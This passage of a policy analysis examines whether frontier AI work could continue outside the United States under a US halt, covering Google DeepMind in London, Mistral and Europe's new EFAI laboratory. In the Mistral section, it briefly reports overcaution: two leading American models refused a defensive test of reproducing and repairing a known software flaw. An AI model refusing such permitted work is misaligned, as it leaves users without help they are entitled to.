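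American law claims some authority over chips already installed. Under the November rule, a foreign data centre that starts renting significant compute to Chinese companies needs a licence, even if it bought its chips years earlier. Data centres that were already doing so must get a licence within 90 days or face "future export restrictions". That threat works because data centres want to buy more chips. A developer that the United States had already cut off completely would have no future chip purchases to lose, so the United States would have to rely on fines, financial sanctions or pressure on the developer's government.

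## Google DeepMind in London

Google DeepMind is the closest thing to a frontier laboratory outside the United States and China. Some of the thousands of people at Google's King's Cross campus in London help build Gemini, the company's main family of models. But Google funds the laboratory and supplies its computers, so London's frontier researchers lack much of what they would need to work independently.

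### From start-up to Google division

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Their early backers included Elon Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who also advised them. On 26 January 2014, Google confirmed that it was buying the company, after Facebook had ended its own talks. Reports of the price ranged from $400 million to $650 million, according to doc.surf, an online encyclopedia. Two days before the announcement, the founders resigned as directors of the British company and three new directors joined, according to DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014). One of the new directors, Kenneth Yi, was still on the board in 2025.

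The founders continued to lead the research. DeepMind became famous for AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Google's parent company, Alphabet, covered the costs. DeepMind lost $649 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off about $1.5 billion that DeepMind owed it, according to AIwire's *DeepMind, Google's AI Unit, Reports Big Loss* (2020).

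DeepMind's leaders spent years trying to win more independence from Google. They failed in April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its AI laboratory in California, to respond faster to OpenAI's ChatGPT.

### Who builds Gemini, and where

The merged laboratory still had researchers on two continents, which slowed decisions and frustrated staff in both places, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*. Control then moved to California in stages. In June 2025 Google made DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief AI architect and said he would move there from London, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu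 took over daily operations and now reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Fortune (2026).

Hassabis has stayed in London to work on strategy. Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important AI coding effort, has moved to California. Several other senior people have left the company, and Kavukcuoglu is the only one of Gemini's joint leaders still at Google. Google insists that London remains an important hub.

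The number of people working on Gemini in London is uncertain. Alessi (2026), in *We're expanding our London home in King's Cross*, says only that thousands of staff there help build products such as Gemini, Search and YouTube. According to ITPro's *Google snaps up former UK HQ amid AI-driven spike in rents*, the campus has room for about 7,000 people, including Google's advertising, sales and search staff. According to Wikipedia's article *Google DeepMind*, the whole laboratory had about 6,000 people in 2025, including those in California.

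DeepMind's London company had £826 million in staff and related costs in 2023. If each person cost an average of £400,000 a year, including shares, that would pay for about 2,000 people. The average is a guess, but even half as many people would far exceed the roughly 150 whom David Luan would trust with a very large compute budget. DeepMind probably has enough researchers in London for a frontier team, though fewer of its leaders are there than two years ago.

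Google released four new versions of Gemini in the autumn of 2026, called Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, and the Financial Times reported that they compete with rivals at the top of industry benchmarks, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026). Three months earlier, Google had been months late with its most powerful model. The recovery came after the move to California, but Google had probably started work on these models before August, so it provides little evidence about whether London mattered less than managers thought. Kavukcuoglu said that AI models increasingly help to develop their successors. If so, a London team that lost access to Gemini would lose some of its research capacity as well as a product.

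### What the London company owns

DeepMind Technologies Limited, DeepMind's legal entity in Britain, owns very little. It earned £1,325 million in 2024, all from research for other Alphabet companies, according to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for that year. Other Alphabet companies employ its entire workforce. Its directors judged that it could keep trading because Google LLC, an American company, had promised to support it for at least twelve months after they signed the accounts in July 2025.

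DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), which covers 2023, values the company's physical property at £284,000. Nearly all of that was furniture, and its computers had a book value of zero. About 60 per cent of its total assets, £332 million, was owed to it by other Alphabet companies, including money in a shared cash pool, so a government that seized DeepMind would mostly acquire claims on the rest of the group.

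On 31 October 2019 DeepMind transferred intellectual property to another company in the group as part of a wider reorganisation. It now does research as a service for other Alphabet companies, so they presumably own the results, including the weights of Gemini. The accounts cover only the British company, but that is the company over which Britain has the clearest authority.

The company does little computing itself. In 2024 it used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, including heating, an average of about 840 kilowatts. If all of that went to computing, it would run about 750 H100-equivalents at the ratio of power to chips used earlier for Colossus 2. Researchers in London must therefore train large models on computers that other parts of Google run.

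Most of those computers use Google's own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Google designs them in the United States and, like Nvidia, relies on TSMC to make them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that TPUs account for almost 4 million (range 3.1 million to 4.5 million) of Google's roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. Google installs TPUs in its own data centres. Almost all of its AI data centres are in the United States, according to Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, although Redwood could not find good figures for where each company's chips are.

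Google has one data centre of its own in Britain, at Waltham Cross, north of London, which cost £790 million. At the price Scher and colleagues use for H100s, that (about $1 billion) would buy about 32,000, just enough to repeat Grok 4's estimated training run in a year. But the money also had to cover land and a building, and a data centre that serves Google's ordinary products need not be full of AI chips. Google may add more later.

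The London team also depends on code, data and tools that it shares with California. Google has published JAX, the library its researchers use to write much of their code. JAX runs on Nvidia's chips as well as on TPUs, which would help a team that had to change hardware. But the systems that schedule training runs across thousands of TPUs, store the data and recover from failures are private, and a team outside Google would have to rebuild them.

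Alphabet plans to spend about $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, more than a hundred times what DeepMind's British company earned in 2024. No British source of money is close to that size. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) points out that hosting a company's work does not by itself give a government control. DeepMind is a good example, because Britain has the researchers and offices, but the owner, the money and most of the machines are in the United States.

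### London under each kind of halt

A halt that applied only within US territory would probably let Google DeepMind's London staff continue designing models and writing code, but with fewer chips. They could not start training runs in Google's US data centers, so Google would have to use TPUs abroad. If only 5 per cent of its 5 million H100-equivalents were outside the United States, it would have 250,000 there, eight times what a one-year run the size of Grok 4's needs. Google would have to take chips away from customers and connect enough of them for the run, but it could probably do both.

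Google would also need to send models and training data abroad, which it could do unless the Commerce Department prohibited this by letter. Kavukcuoglu and the other managers in California could go back to London, or they could direct the work from California unless the law also banned planning and supervising a frontier run from the United States. A territorial halt would therefore make London more important to Google than it has been for years.

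If a US halt applied to the whole company, Alphabet would almost certainly comply, which would end frontier development in London. Staff there could presumably still work on AlphaFold and other specialised research, depending on how broadly the law defined frontier development. Any who wanted to continue frontier work on their own would have no claim on the model weights, the chips or their salaries.

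Supply controls would have little further effect on a team that had already stopped. They would mostly affect anyone who left Google to restart the work at a new company, because that company would need to buy or rent American chips.

### Could a frontier company move out of the United States?

A territorial halt would give American laboratories a reason to move abroad. Redwood Research, an American AI safety organisation, argues that they probably could not, because the president could stop them with existing powers. It considers a company that wants to escape the American government's influence completely, for instance after a political dispute or strict new regulation, and so would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property.

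The president could block the chips through export controls. Moving a controlled chip from a data centre in Texas to one in Canada is an export even if the owner stays the same, and the government can refuse a licence. He could block the money through the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets him freeze assets and prohibit transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, once he has declared an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. Neither step needs approval from Congress, and violating either set of rules can lead to prison. A court ruled against tariffs that Trump had based on IEEPA, but Redwood Research thinks the ruling makes little difference here, because tariffs are taxes and a ban on a transaction is not.

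A company could not move in secret either. Smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time, while a frontier company would need to move millions. Hundreds of staff would have to relocate, and banks, cloud providers and shipping companies would face penalties for helping. A company that abandoned its American assets and left would lose its data centres, its American investors and access to nearly every large international bank. It could not legally take its models, and Redwood Research doubts that the company's staff would remember enough to compete with the companies that stayed.

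Redwood Research expects strong political support for stopping such a move, even to an allied country. It points out that the United States threatened sanctions to make European companies comply with its policy on Iran, and pressed allies to restrict chip exports to China.

The US government has a strong legal case for blocking chips but a less certain one for blocking models. IEEPA exempts most information and "informational materials", and in 2020 a federal judge relied partly on that exemption when he blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok. The exemption does not protect information covered by export controls, so the government could try to put model weights under those controls first. It would then face the same questions about its authority that the June 2026 order raised.

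The argument also depends on the president wanting to keep the companies at home, as presidents can ordinarily be expected to. But Trump opposes a slowdown, and if Congress imposed a territorial halt over his veto, he might prefer Google to train in Britain than nowhere. He could then choose not to use the powers Redwood Research describes. A president who supported the halt could use them to make it close to company-wide.

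### What changes when the staff are already abroad

DeepMind avoids several of the obstacles to moving AI work out of the United States. Its London researchers already have homes, offices and work permits in Britain, so Google could expand its work there without a dramatic announcement or asking anyone to emigrate. Google also owns chips in other countries, so it would not have to ship them out of the United States, although American export rules would still apply to them.

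This mostly helps Google shift work to London while remaining an American company. It does much less for a London team that wanted to break away, because the American government could still stop Google LLC from sending money, freeze accounts, block access to the weights and order the data centres to close the team's accounts. Google would probably close the data-centre accounts itself.

Redwood Research expects a company that left without its models to fall behind rivals in the United States, but this part of its case is weaker if those rivals have halted. The former DeepMind researchers would then be chasing a fixed level of capability, with the usual advantages of a latecomer and experience of building models at or near that level. They might lose a year or two to rebuilding and still make progress, provided that someone supplied them with chips.

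### What British law could do

The British government has some power to resist American orders. The Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 lets ministers forbid people who do business in Britain to comply with foreign trade controls that apply outside the foreign country's territory and harm British trading interests. The government used it in 1982, after President Reagan extended American export controls to foreign companies supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Ministers ordered several companies, including the turbine maker John Brown Engineering, to honour their contracts. France went further and requisitioned compressors from the French subsidiary of Dresser, an American company. The US government imposed sanctions on the companies that delivered, but Reagan lifted them in November.

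The 1982 dispute over Dresser France is the best precedent for keeping an American-owned subsidiary at work against the US government's wishes, and the European governments largely won. But the compressors in that dispute were already in France. A British minister could order Google's staff in London to keep training a model, but the order would achieve nothing if the computers were in Iowa.

Britain has also taken control of a foreign-owned company quickly. In April 2025, Parliament passed a law in one day that let ministers direct the operations of British Steel, because its Chinese owner, Jingye, seemed likely to close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. Parliament could pass a similar law for Google's Waltham Cross site, but the government would then need Google's chips to keep working without Google's engineers, who could presumably shut down much of the site's software from California.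 Government control would be more likely to work at a locally owned site with Nvidia chips and published software.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 is less useful. It lets ministers block or reverse the purchase of sensitive companies and assets, including software and intellectual property, but only for deals since November 2020, so it cannot undo the sale of DeepMind in 2014. It might prevent Alphabet from moving valuable property out of Britain, but DeepMind had already transferred intellectual property to another group company in 2019.

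The government's agreement with the company does not fill this gap. In December 2025 Hassabis and the technology minister, Liz Kendall, signed a 36-month agreement on AI in public services, science and security, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind, UK govt sign agreement on AI opportunities and security* (2025). City AM reports that British scientists get priority access to DeepMind's tools and that Google will develop a version of Gemini for schools. These benefits go to users of the technology, and Google could withdraw them if American law required it.

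British ministers might not want to resist a US halt. Britain works closely with the United States on intelligence and testing AI models, and it might well join a halt that Washington had adopted for safety reasons. The legal powers would matter mainly if the two governments disagreed.

### Public computers and new companies

If Google stopped, researchers in Britain could use public computers. The largest is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. The whole machine, running at half its peak speed with 16-bit numbers, would perform about 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, just under California's threshold for a frontier model. Matching the estimated compute of the Grok 4 training run would take nearly six years, or three with 8-bit numbers. Adding Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge, would make little difference.

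Isambard-AI serves many research groups, and nobody plans to give it to one team for a year. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating a national supercomputer as equivalent to a private training cluster. A government could change the access rules in an emergency, but Isambard-AI would still have too few chips.

The government has promised to expand public AI computing about twentyfold by 2030. That would be around 110,000 H100-equivalents, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in about three and a half months if they were all in one place and available to one developer. Neither is likely, since the programme is meant to serve universities and companies across the country. The extra chips will probably be American, so supply controls imposed before 2030 could stop the expansion before it is complete.

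Private clusters may be more useful. In September 2025 Microsoft and the British company Nscale announced a cluster of about 23,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips at Loughton, in Essex. Their combined peak speed would equal that of nearly 60,000 H100s, well above the minimum for a one-year training run. Microsoft is the customer, so a company-wide halt would stop it from training frontier models there. If Microsoft's contract and American export rules allowed it, Nscale could then look for another tenant, and the British government could help that tenant pay.

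Britain's programme for independent AI is small beside these costs. In 2025 the government set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies. That is a little over 1 per cent of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. Britain also has less private AI investment than the United States, at $4.5 billion against $109.1 billion in 2024, according to Prabhakar and colleagues.

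David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, founded the most promising new company, Ineffable Intelligence, after leaving DeepMind earlier in 2026. The company raised $1.1 billion in its first round, equal to almost a quarter of all private AI investment in Britain in 2024. At Scher and colleagues' price, that would buy about 35,000 H100s, with nothing left for electricity or staff. This is enough to attempt a model near a fixed frontier, especially if the company rented chips, but not to match what the leaders now spend each year.

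It may not want to attempt that. In 2025, Silver and the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI should learn mainly from its own experience, by acting and seeing what happens, and less from human writing. A company that follows this approach has less use for distillation and could take longer to produce a general-purpose model. If the approach worked, though, it would be one of the few ways a small laboratory could catch up to the American level and then surpass it. It would still need large amounts of compute, because the system has to generate the experience it learns from.

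Others who leave DeepMind often move elsewhere or do different work. Simon Bouton, DeepMind's chief experience officer, plans to join CuspAI, a British start-up that designs new materials with AI, according to The Straits Times. Arthur Mensch left DeepMind and co-founded Mistral in Paris. Many others have joined OpenAI and Anthropic, which would also have to stop if the halt applied to entire companies.

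A halt would make it easier for Ineffable Intelligence or a new company to hire, since hundreds of experienced people in London could no longer do the work they joined DeepMind to do. Some would have to wait before moving. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had barred some of its British staff from joining competitors for up to a year, while continuing to pay them. Google could release them or Parliament could make such clauses unenforceable, and either would be much quicker than building a data centre for them.

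## Mistral in France

Mistral AI, based in Paris, is the strongest AI developer outside the United States and China that does not belong to a larger technology company. Unlike Google DeepMind in London, it trains its models on chips in its own European data centres. It publishes the weights of many of its models. Mistral has a small fraction of the chips and money of the leading American developers, and its best model trails theirs and several Chinese ones.

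### From Mistral 7B to Mistral Large 4

Three French researchers founded Mistral in April 2023, according to the systems-analysis.ru wiki page *Mistral AI*. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, came from Google DeepMind. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who run science and technology respectively, came from Meta's AI research group.

Their first model, Mistral 7B, came out that September. It had about 7 billion parameters, and anyone could download it and use it for almost any purpose. In December 2023 Mistral released Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. The memory it needs depends on its total number of parameters, while the computation needed to train and run it depends mostly on how many are active for each token.

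Mistral returned to this design two years later with Mistral Large 3, its first mixture-of-experts model since the Mixtral series, according to eWeek's *Mistral 3 Launches for Open AI Era*. Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active. Mistral trained it on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips and released it under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that allows commercial use. Mistral Small 4 followed under the same licence in March 2026. Mistral (2026) described it as its first model to combine step-by-step reasoning, image understanding and coding, which had needed three separate models.

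Mistral's current flagship is Mistral Large 4, which the company nicknamed Le Chonk. On 6 October 2026 Mistral opened a preview to customers and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. The model handles text and images and has about 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active according to the announcement and about 52 billion according to the later documentation. Mistral says it trained the model from scratch on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. If so, the model's quality does not come from another developer's weights, but outsiders cannot check whether the training data includes text written by other models.

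Mistral released the weights as promised, and they have been on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, since 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported the release the same day. The published model is better than the preview because Mistral gave it three more weeks of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for completing tasks. By Mistral's figures, it scored 41 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, up from 28 per cent for the preview.

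The licence is stricter than before. Users may run the model on their own machines, train it further and build commercial products with it, but they need a separate licence from Mistral to offer it as a hosted service. Even so, nobody can now recall the weights, and another developer could start from Large 4 if Mistral lost its suppliers or funding.

### How Large 4 compares with the leaders

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models independently, combines several benchmarks into one score, the Intelligence Index. It sometimes changes the benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a version. The Large 4 preview scored 38 on version 4.3.2, the highest of any model from outside the United States and China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. The table compares it with the Chinese models scored on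 that version and two leading American models.

| Model | Country | Score | Parameters, total | Parameters, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | 58 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | 53 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | China | 46 | 1.0 trillion | 42 billion |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 45 | 753 billion | 40 billion |
| Kimi K3 | China | 44 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
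| GLM-5.3-Flash | China | 42 | 320 billion | 18 billion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 39 | 552 billion | 16 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | France | 38 | 1.05 trillion | 49–52 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 36 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |

The two American scores are Artificial Analysis' figures from September 2026 and may come from a slightly earlier revision of version 4.3. By these figures, the preview was 20 points behind the leader. It was 8 points behind the best Chinese model. Size does not explain that 8-point gap, because GLM-5.3-Flash beat Large 4 with about a third of its active parameters. The Chinese company Z.ai therefore seems to have got more from its data and training methods. Large 4 was also expensive to run, costing $1.13 per index task at list price, compared with $0.13 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

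Two days before Mistral published the weights, Artificial Analysis replaced this version with a harder one, version 5, in which tests with private questions or answers make up 60 per cent of the score. Claude Opus 5.5 again scored 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 57. GLM-5.3 fell from 45 to 32, tying it with a newer version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for the best score among models with published weights. Public benchmarks had probably inflated the open models' scores. Mistral's documentation for Large 4 says that Chinese open models are ahead of it on the index, according to news.at. If that refers to version 5, Large 4 scores below 32, at least 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

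Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. It reports that Large 4 scored 19.7 per cent on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a software project's maintainer would accept the model's work, against 19.3 per cent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But Artificial Analysis, using its own test setup, measured 28 per cent for the newer version of the DeepSeek model and 46 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. Large 4's lead over DeepSeek is therefore doubtful, and it is far behind the American model on either measurement.

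Large 4 does best in cybersecurity. The preview scored 82 per cent on a test in which a model must reproduce a known software flaw and then repair it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused the task, so their scores are little evidence of their skill. A company under attack might still prefer Large 4, to avoid depending on a model that refuses to help or one that a foreign government can switch off, as happened in June.

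A rough calculation helps explain the gap. By a common rule of thumb, the first stage of training takes six FLOP per active parameter for each token. If Large 4 was trained on 30 trillion tokens, a guess based on what is usual for leading models, that stage took 6 × 49 billion × 30 trillion, or about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The 3,800 chips could do this in about four weeks. Even if reinforcement learning doubled the compute, the total would be about a fifth of California's 10^26 FLOP threshold and a twenty-fifth of the estimate for Grok 4.

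The same calculation puts Large 4 close to 10^25 FLOP, the amount of training compute above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. Openly released models are exempt from some of the Act's ordinary duties unless they carry systemic risk. Mistral does not state in its documents how it classifies Large 4, according to news.at. Its next flagship model will almost certainly exceed the threshold.

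### Money and owners

Mistral raised €600 million in June 2024, according to Techzine, a Dutch trade publication. It raised €1.7 billion in its next round, in September 2025, including €1.3 billion from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines.

ASML's €1.3 billion investment made it Mistral's largest shareholder, as the German news agency dpa reports in Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz*. Techzine wrongly calls it the majority shareholder. The round valued Mistral at €11.7 billion including the new money, so ASML's investment bought about 11 per cent. The difference matters because ASML depends on American parts and licences, and a majority owner could decide whether Mistral kept working during a US halt. With 11 per cent, ASML can argue for a decision but cannot impose it.

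In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million (€722 million) to buy chips. The lenders were MUFG of Japan and six banks active in France, including the state investment bank Bpifrance, according to *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU* (Laurent, 2026). Techzine reports that Mistral had not taken on debt to expand its infrastructure before. Mistral must repay the loan whether or not its next model succeeds, which gives it a reason to rent out some of the chips.

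Mistral's largest funding round came in September 2026, when it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung Electronics led the round with the American investor PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which is managed by the Swedish firm EQT. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls it the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. Luxembourg joined as a new investor, and Deutsche Telekom (2026) invested €100 million through its investment arm. The new shares amount to about 14 per cent of the company, so Samsung would own no more than that even if it had supplied all the money. ASML also took part; otherwise its stake would have fallen to between 9 and 10 per cent.

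Several American investors hold shares too, among them Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Lightspeed and funds that BlackRock manages. Their shares do not make Mistral American-owned, and a company-wide halt aimed at American owners would probably not cover it. But the US government could forbid these investors to invest more, and Mistral would then have to rely on European and Asian money.

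These rounds and the loan come to about €6 billion, or $7 billion at the exchange rate of the March loan. That is a lot for a European start-up but little for a frontier developer. Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single round in February 2026, and OpenAI closed a round in March with $122 billion of commitments. OpenAI's expected spending on compute in 2026, $50 billion, is about seven times what Mistral has raised since 2024.

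Mistral can still raise money at home. On 17 November Mensch told an audience in California that the company was preparing to list its shares, though not this year, according to Boursorama's *"Un projet personnel de Macron" ?* (2026). He said Europe was the natural place to do it. His interviewer had called Mistral a kind of personal project of President Emmanuel Macron, who leaves office in spring 2027. Mensch denied this and said he had met most of the candidates to succeed Macron, but he admitted that Macron's backing had been very useful. A less friendly president could make public contracts and state-backed loans harder to get, but most of Mistral's money has come from private companies.

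### What is running

Mistral's main site is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, next to a centre of France's atomic energy commission. Eclairion, a French specialist in densely packed data centres, built the site. The March loan pays for 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips there, which would bring the site to 44 megawatts. Techzine reported in the spring that the site would go online in the second half of 2026.

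Large 4 is the best evidence of how many chips Mistral has running. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300, and served the October preview from the same machines, so at least 3,800 chips were running by the autumn. That is 28 per cent of the 13,800 in the loan, and equals about 9,600 H100s at peak speed. The rest may be in use by customers, waiting for installation or still on order, so the loan total may overstate the size of Mistral's working training cluster.

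Mistral is also building a campus in Sweden, which will cost $1.2 billion according to Techzine. The company aims to have 200 megawatts of capacity in Europe by the end of 2027 and 1 gigawatt by 2030, according to IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026). xAI, an American company, already had close to 1 gigawatt at a single site, Colossus 2, in September 2026.

Laurent recalls that Mistral was to fit out Bruyères-le-Châtel with Fluidstack, a British company that has since become American. By March, according to Bloomberg, Fluidstack had revised its French plans, including a separate project worth about $10 billion, to focus on the United States.

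### How long a frontier run would take

Suppose that all 13,800 chips were installed and available for one training run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A GB300 chip reaches 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second at peak with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia advertises much higher speeds, but these assume shorter numbers or calculations that can skip many zeros. If the cluster achieved 40 per cent of its peak speed, the calculation would be:

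5 × 10^26 ÷ (13,800 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 3.6 × 10^7 seconds, or about 14 months

The cluster almost certainly has 13,800 graphics chips (GPUs), which do the AI calculations. Techzine describes each GB300 as one ordinary processor with two GPUs. If the cluster had 13,800 of these sets, it would have 27,600 GPUs and need only seven months. But an Nvidia rack of 72 of these GPUs draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so 27,600 would need about 50 megawatts, more than the whole site is due to have. Laurent also counts 13,800 GPUs.

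The assumptions about speed move the answer a good deal:

| Share of peak speed | 13,800 chips, 16-bit | 13,800 chips, 8-bit | 3,800 chips, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 18 months | 9 months | 67 months |
| 40 per cent | 14 months | 7 months | 50 months |
| 50 per cent | 11 months | 5.5 months | 40 months |

With 16-bit numbers, the cluster would have to run at 46 per cent of its peak speed to finish within a year. DeepSeek has trained successfully with 8-bit numbers, but this takes more engineering to keep the training stable. The last column may be the most important, because it is based on the 3,800 chips that Mistral has used for a single model. With that many chips, the run would take more than four years at 40 per cent of peak speed.

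By this estimate, Mistral is close to frontier-capable only if it uses the whole cluster for one model, everything works well, and Grok 4 is still a fair measure of the frontier. The last condition is the least likely to hold. If the largest runs of mid-2026 used 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the full cluster would need four and a half years to complete one at 40 per cent of peak speed.

The planned expansion would change this. Bruyères-le-Châtel pairs 13,800 chips with 44 megawatts, and at that ratio 200 megawatts would power about 63,000 chips. The number could be much higher, because Mistral has not specified how much of the 44 megawatts the GB300s will use. Even 63,000 chips could complete a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP in about a year if they worked as one cluster. But Mistral will divide them between France and Sweden, and between its own research and its customers. It has not yet bought most of these chips,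 and supply controls would stop it from doing so.

The September money could cover much of that bill. The March loan works out at about $60,000 per chip. At that price, €3 billion would buy around 57,000 more chips but leave nothing for buildings, electricity or salaries.

### Research laboratory or cloud company?

Mistral says the September round "will significantly expand" its frontier research. In the same statement, it promises more infrastructure, faster commercial growth and a larger international presence, without saying how it will divide the €3 billion among the four.

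Some evidence supports the research claim. The 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips used to train Large 4 have about 3.2 times the combined peak speed of the 3,000 H200s used for Large 3, which came out ten months earlier. If the two runs lasted equally long, Mistral's training compute is growing about fourfold a year. That matches the leaders' recent pace, although Mistral started far behind them. Mistral also trained a trillion-parameter model from scratch, when a company that only wanted to sell services could have adapted a Chinese open model for much less money.

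But much of Mistral's work looks like that of a cloud and services company. In early 2026 it bought Koyeb, a French cloud provider, to strengthen Mistral Compute, its business renting out chips of the same GB300 type. Its Forge service helps customers train their own models. Mistral claims more than 125 large customers in 20 countries, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC. Deutsche Telekom describes its investment as a first step towards a partnership that would combine its German infrastructure and customers with Mistral's models and software. The new licence for Large 4 also protects Mistral's cloud business by reserving hosted services for Mistral and its licensees.

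In California, Mensch described Mistral as a "horizontal" platform on which customers build their own systems. He said OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, try to capture as much value as possible in one industry after another. He considers both strategies valid. Techzine suggests that broader use of Mistral's own data centres could let it avoid OpenAI's difficulty in finding a profitable business.

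The two activities can support each other. Customers pay for data centres that Mistral could not otherwise afford, and Mistral says it trained Large 4 with the same software it sells through Forge. But both activities need chips, and Mistral cannot use a chip to serve a customer and train its next flagship model at the same time. A contract may also prevent Mistral from taking the chip back.

The agreement with Microsoft raises this problem on a larger scale. In July 2026 the two companies announced a deal worth several billion euros to expand AI infrastructure in Europe and bring advanced models into sensitive companies and public bodies, according to dpa. Any capacity Microsoft buys from Mistral under the deal gives Mistral a reliable income and banks a reason to lend to it, but leaves fewer chips for Mistral's researchers. A company-wide halt would not automatically return those chips,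 because Microsoft could keep using them to run existing models for its customers.

Mistral has also announced a partnership with HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. HUMAIN is building large data centres and has much more money behind it than Mistral, so it could become an important customer or a source of compute. But Saudi Arabia is one of roughly 40 countries for which advanced American chips need an export licence, and France is not. Any training that Mistral moved there would therefore depend more directly on Washington's permission than training at Bruyères-le-Châtel.

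The clearest sign of Mistral's direction will be how many chips it uses to train its next large model. If the successor to Large 4 again trains on fewer than 4,000 chips while Mistral's total grows past 50,000, Mistral will have become mainly a cloud company. If it uses a third or more of that larger total for one run, it could complete a training run of Grok 4's estimated size within about a year.

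## Europe's planned joint laboratory and public compute

On 2 December 2026, seven European governments and the European Commission, the EU's executive, launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) at a summit in Paris. The initiative will mainly create the European Future AI Lab, a new non-profit frontier laboratory due to open in the second quarter of 2027. The laboratory has funding pledges, two named corporate partners and an advisory committee, but no director or research staff yet, so it would still be hiring if the United States halted in 2027.

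### What the seven governments announced

The founders are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, according to the French president's office (Élysée, 2026, *L'Europe lance EFAI*). Other countries can join later. The project had been in preparation for most of the year. In February its planners had still not settled the funding, location or leadership (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*).

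Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* gives the most detailed account of the launch. The seven European governments will form a consortium to pool computing time on public machines. The consortium will own the laboratory, which will recruit researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time among the projects. Each country must first approve its participation, which could easily delay the opening.

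The advisory committee will help choose the director, the first research themes and the rules for sharing public compute, but it has no power to run the laboratory. Its members include two well-known scientists, Bernhard Schölkopf, a director at Germany's Max Planck institutes, and Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS.

The French government values the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners have promised €800 million of that over five years. The two named so far are the American chip maker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl. They will contribute money, computing time and engineering help, but nobody has published how much of it is money. The €800 million averages €160 million a year, less than 0.4 per cent of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026.

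It is also unclear whether the laboratory will try to build a frontier model. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes the laboratory's purpose as work on frontier models that would reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. But Libnanews lists its research aims as models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation and tools for science. A model of the physical world, or world model, predicts how a scene will change after an action, which is useful for robots. These aims do not include a general-purpose model to rival Claude or GPT, though the future director could change them.

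The founders want the laboratory to practise open science and to create companies from its results. They have not decided on licences for its models, so it is too early to know whether other developers could build on them.

### How much computing time the laboratory would get

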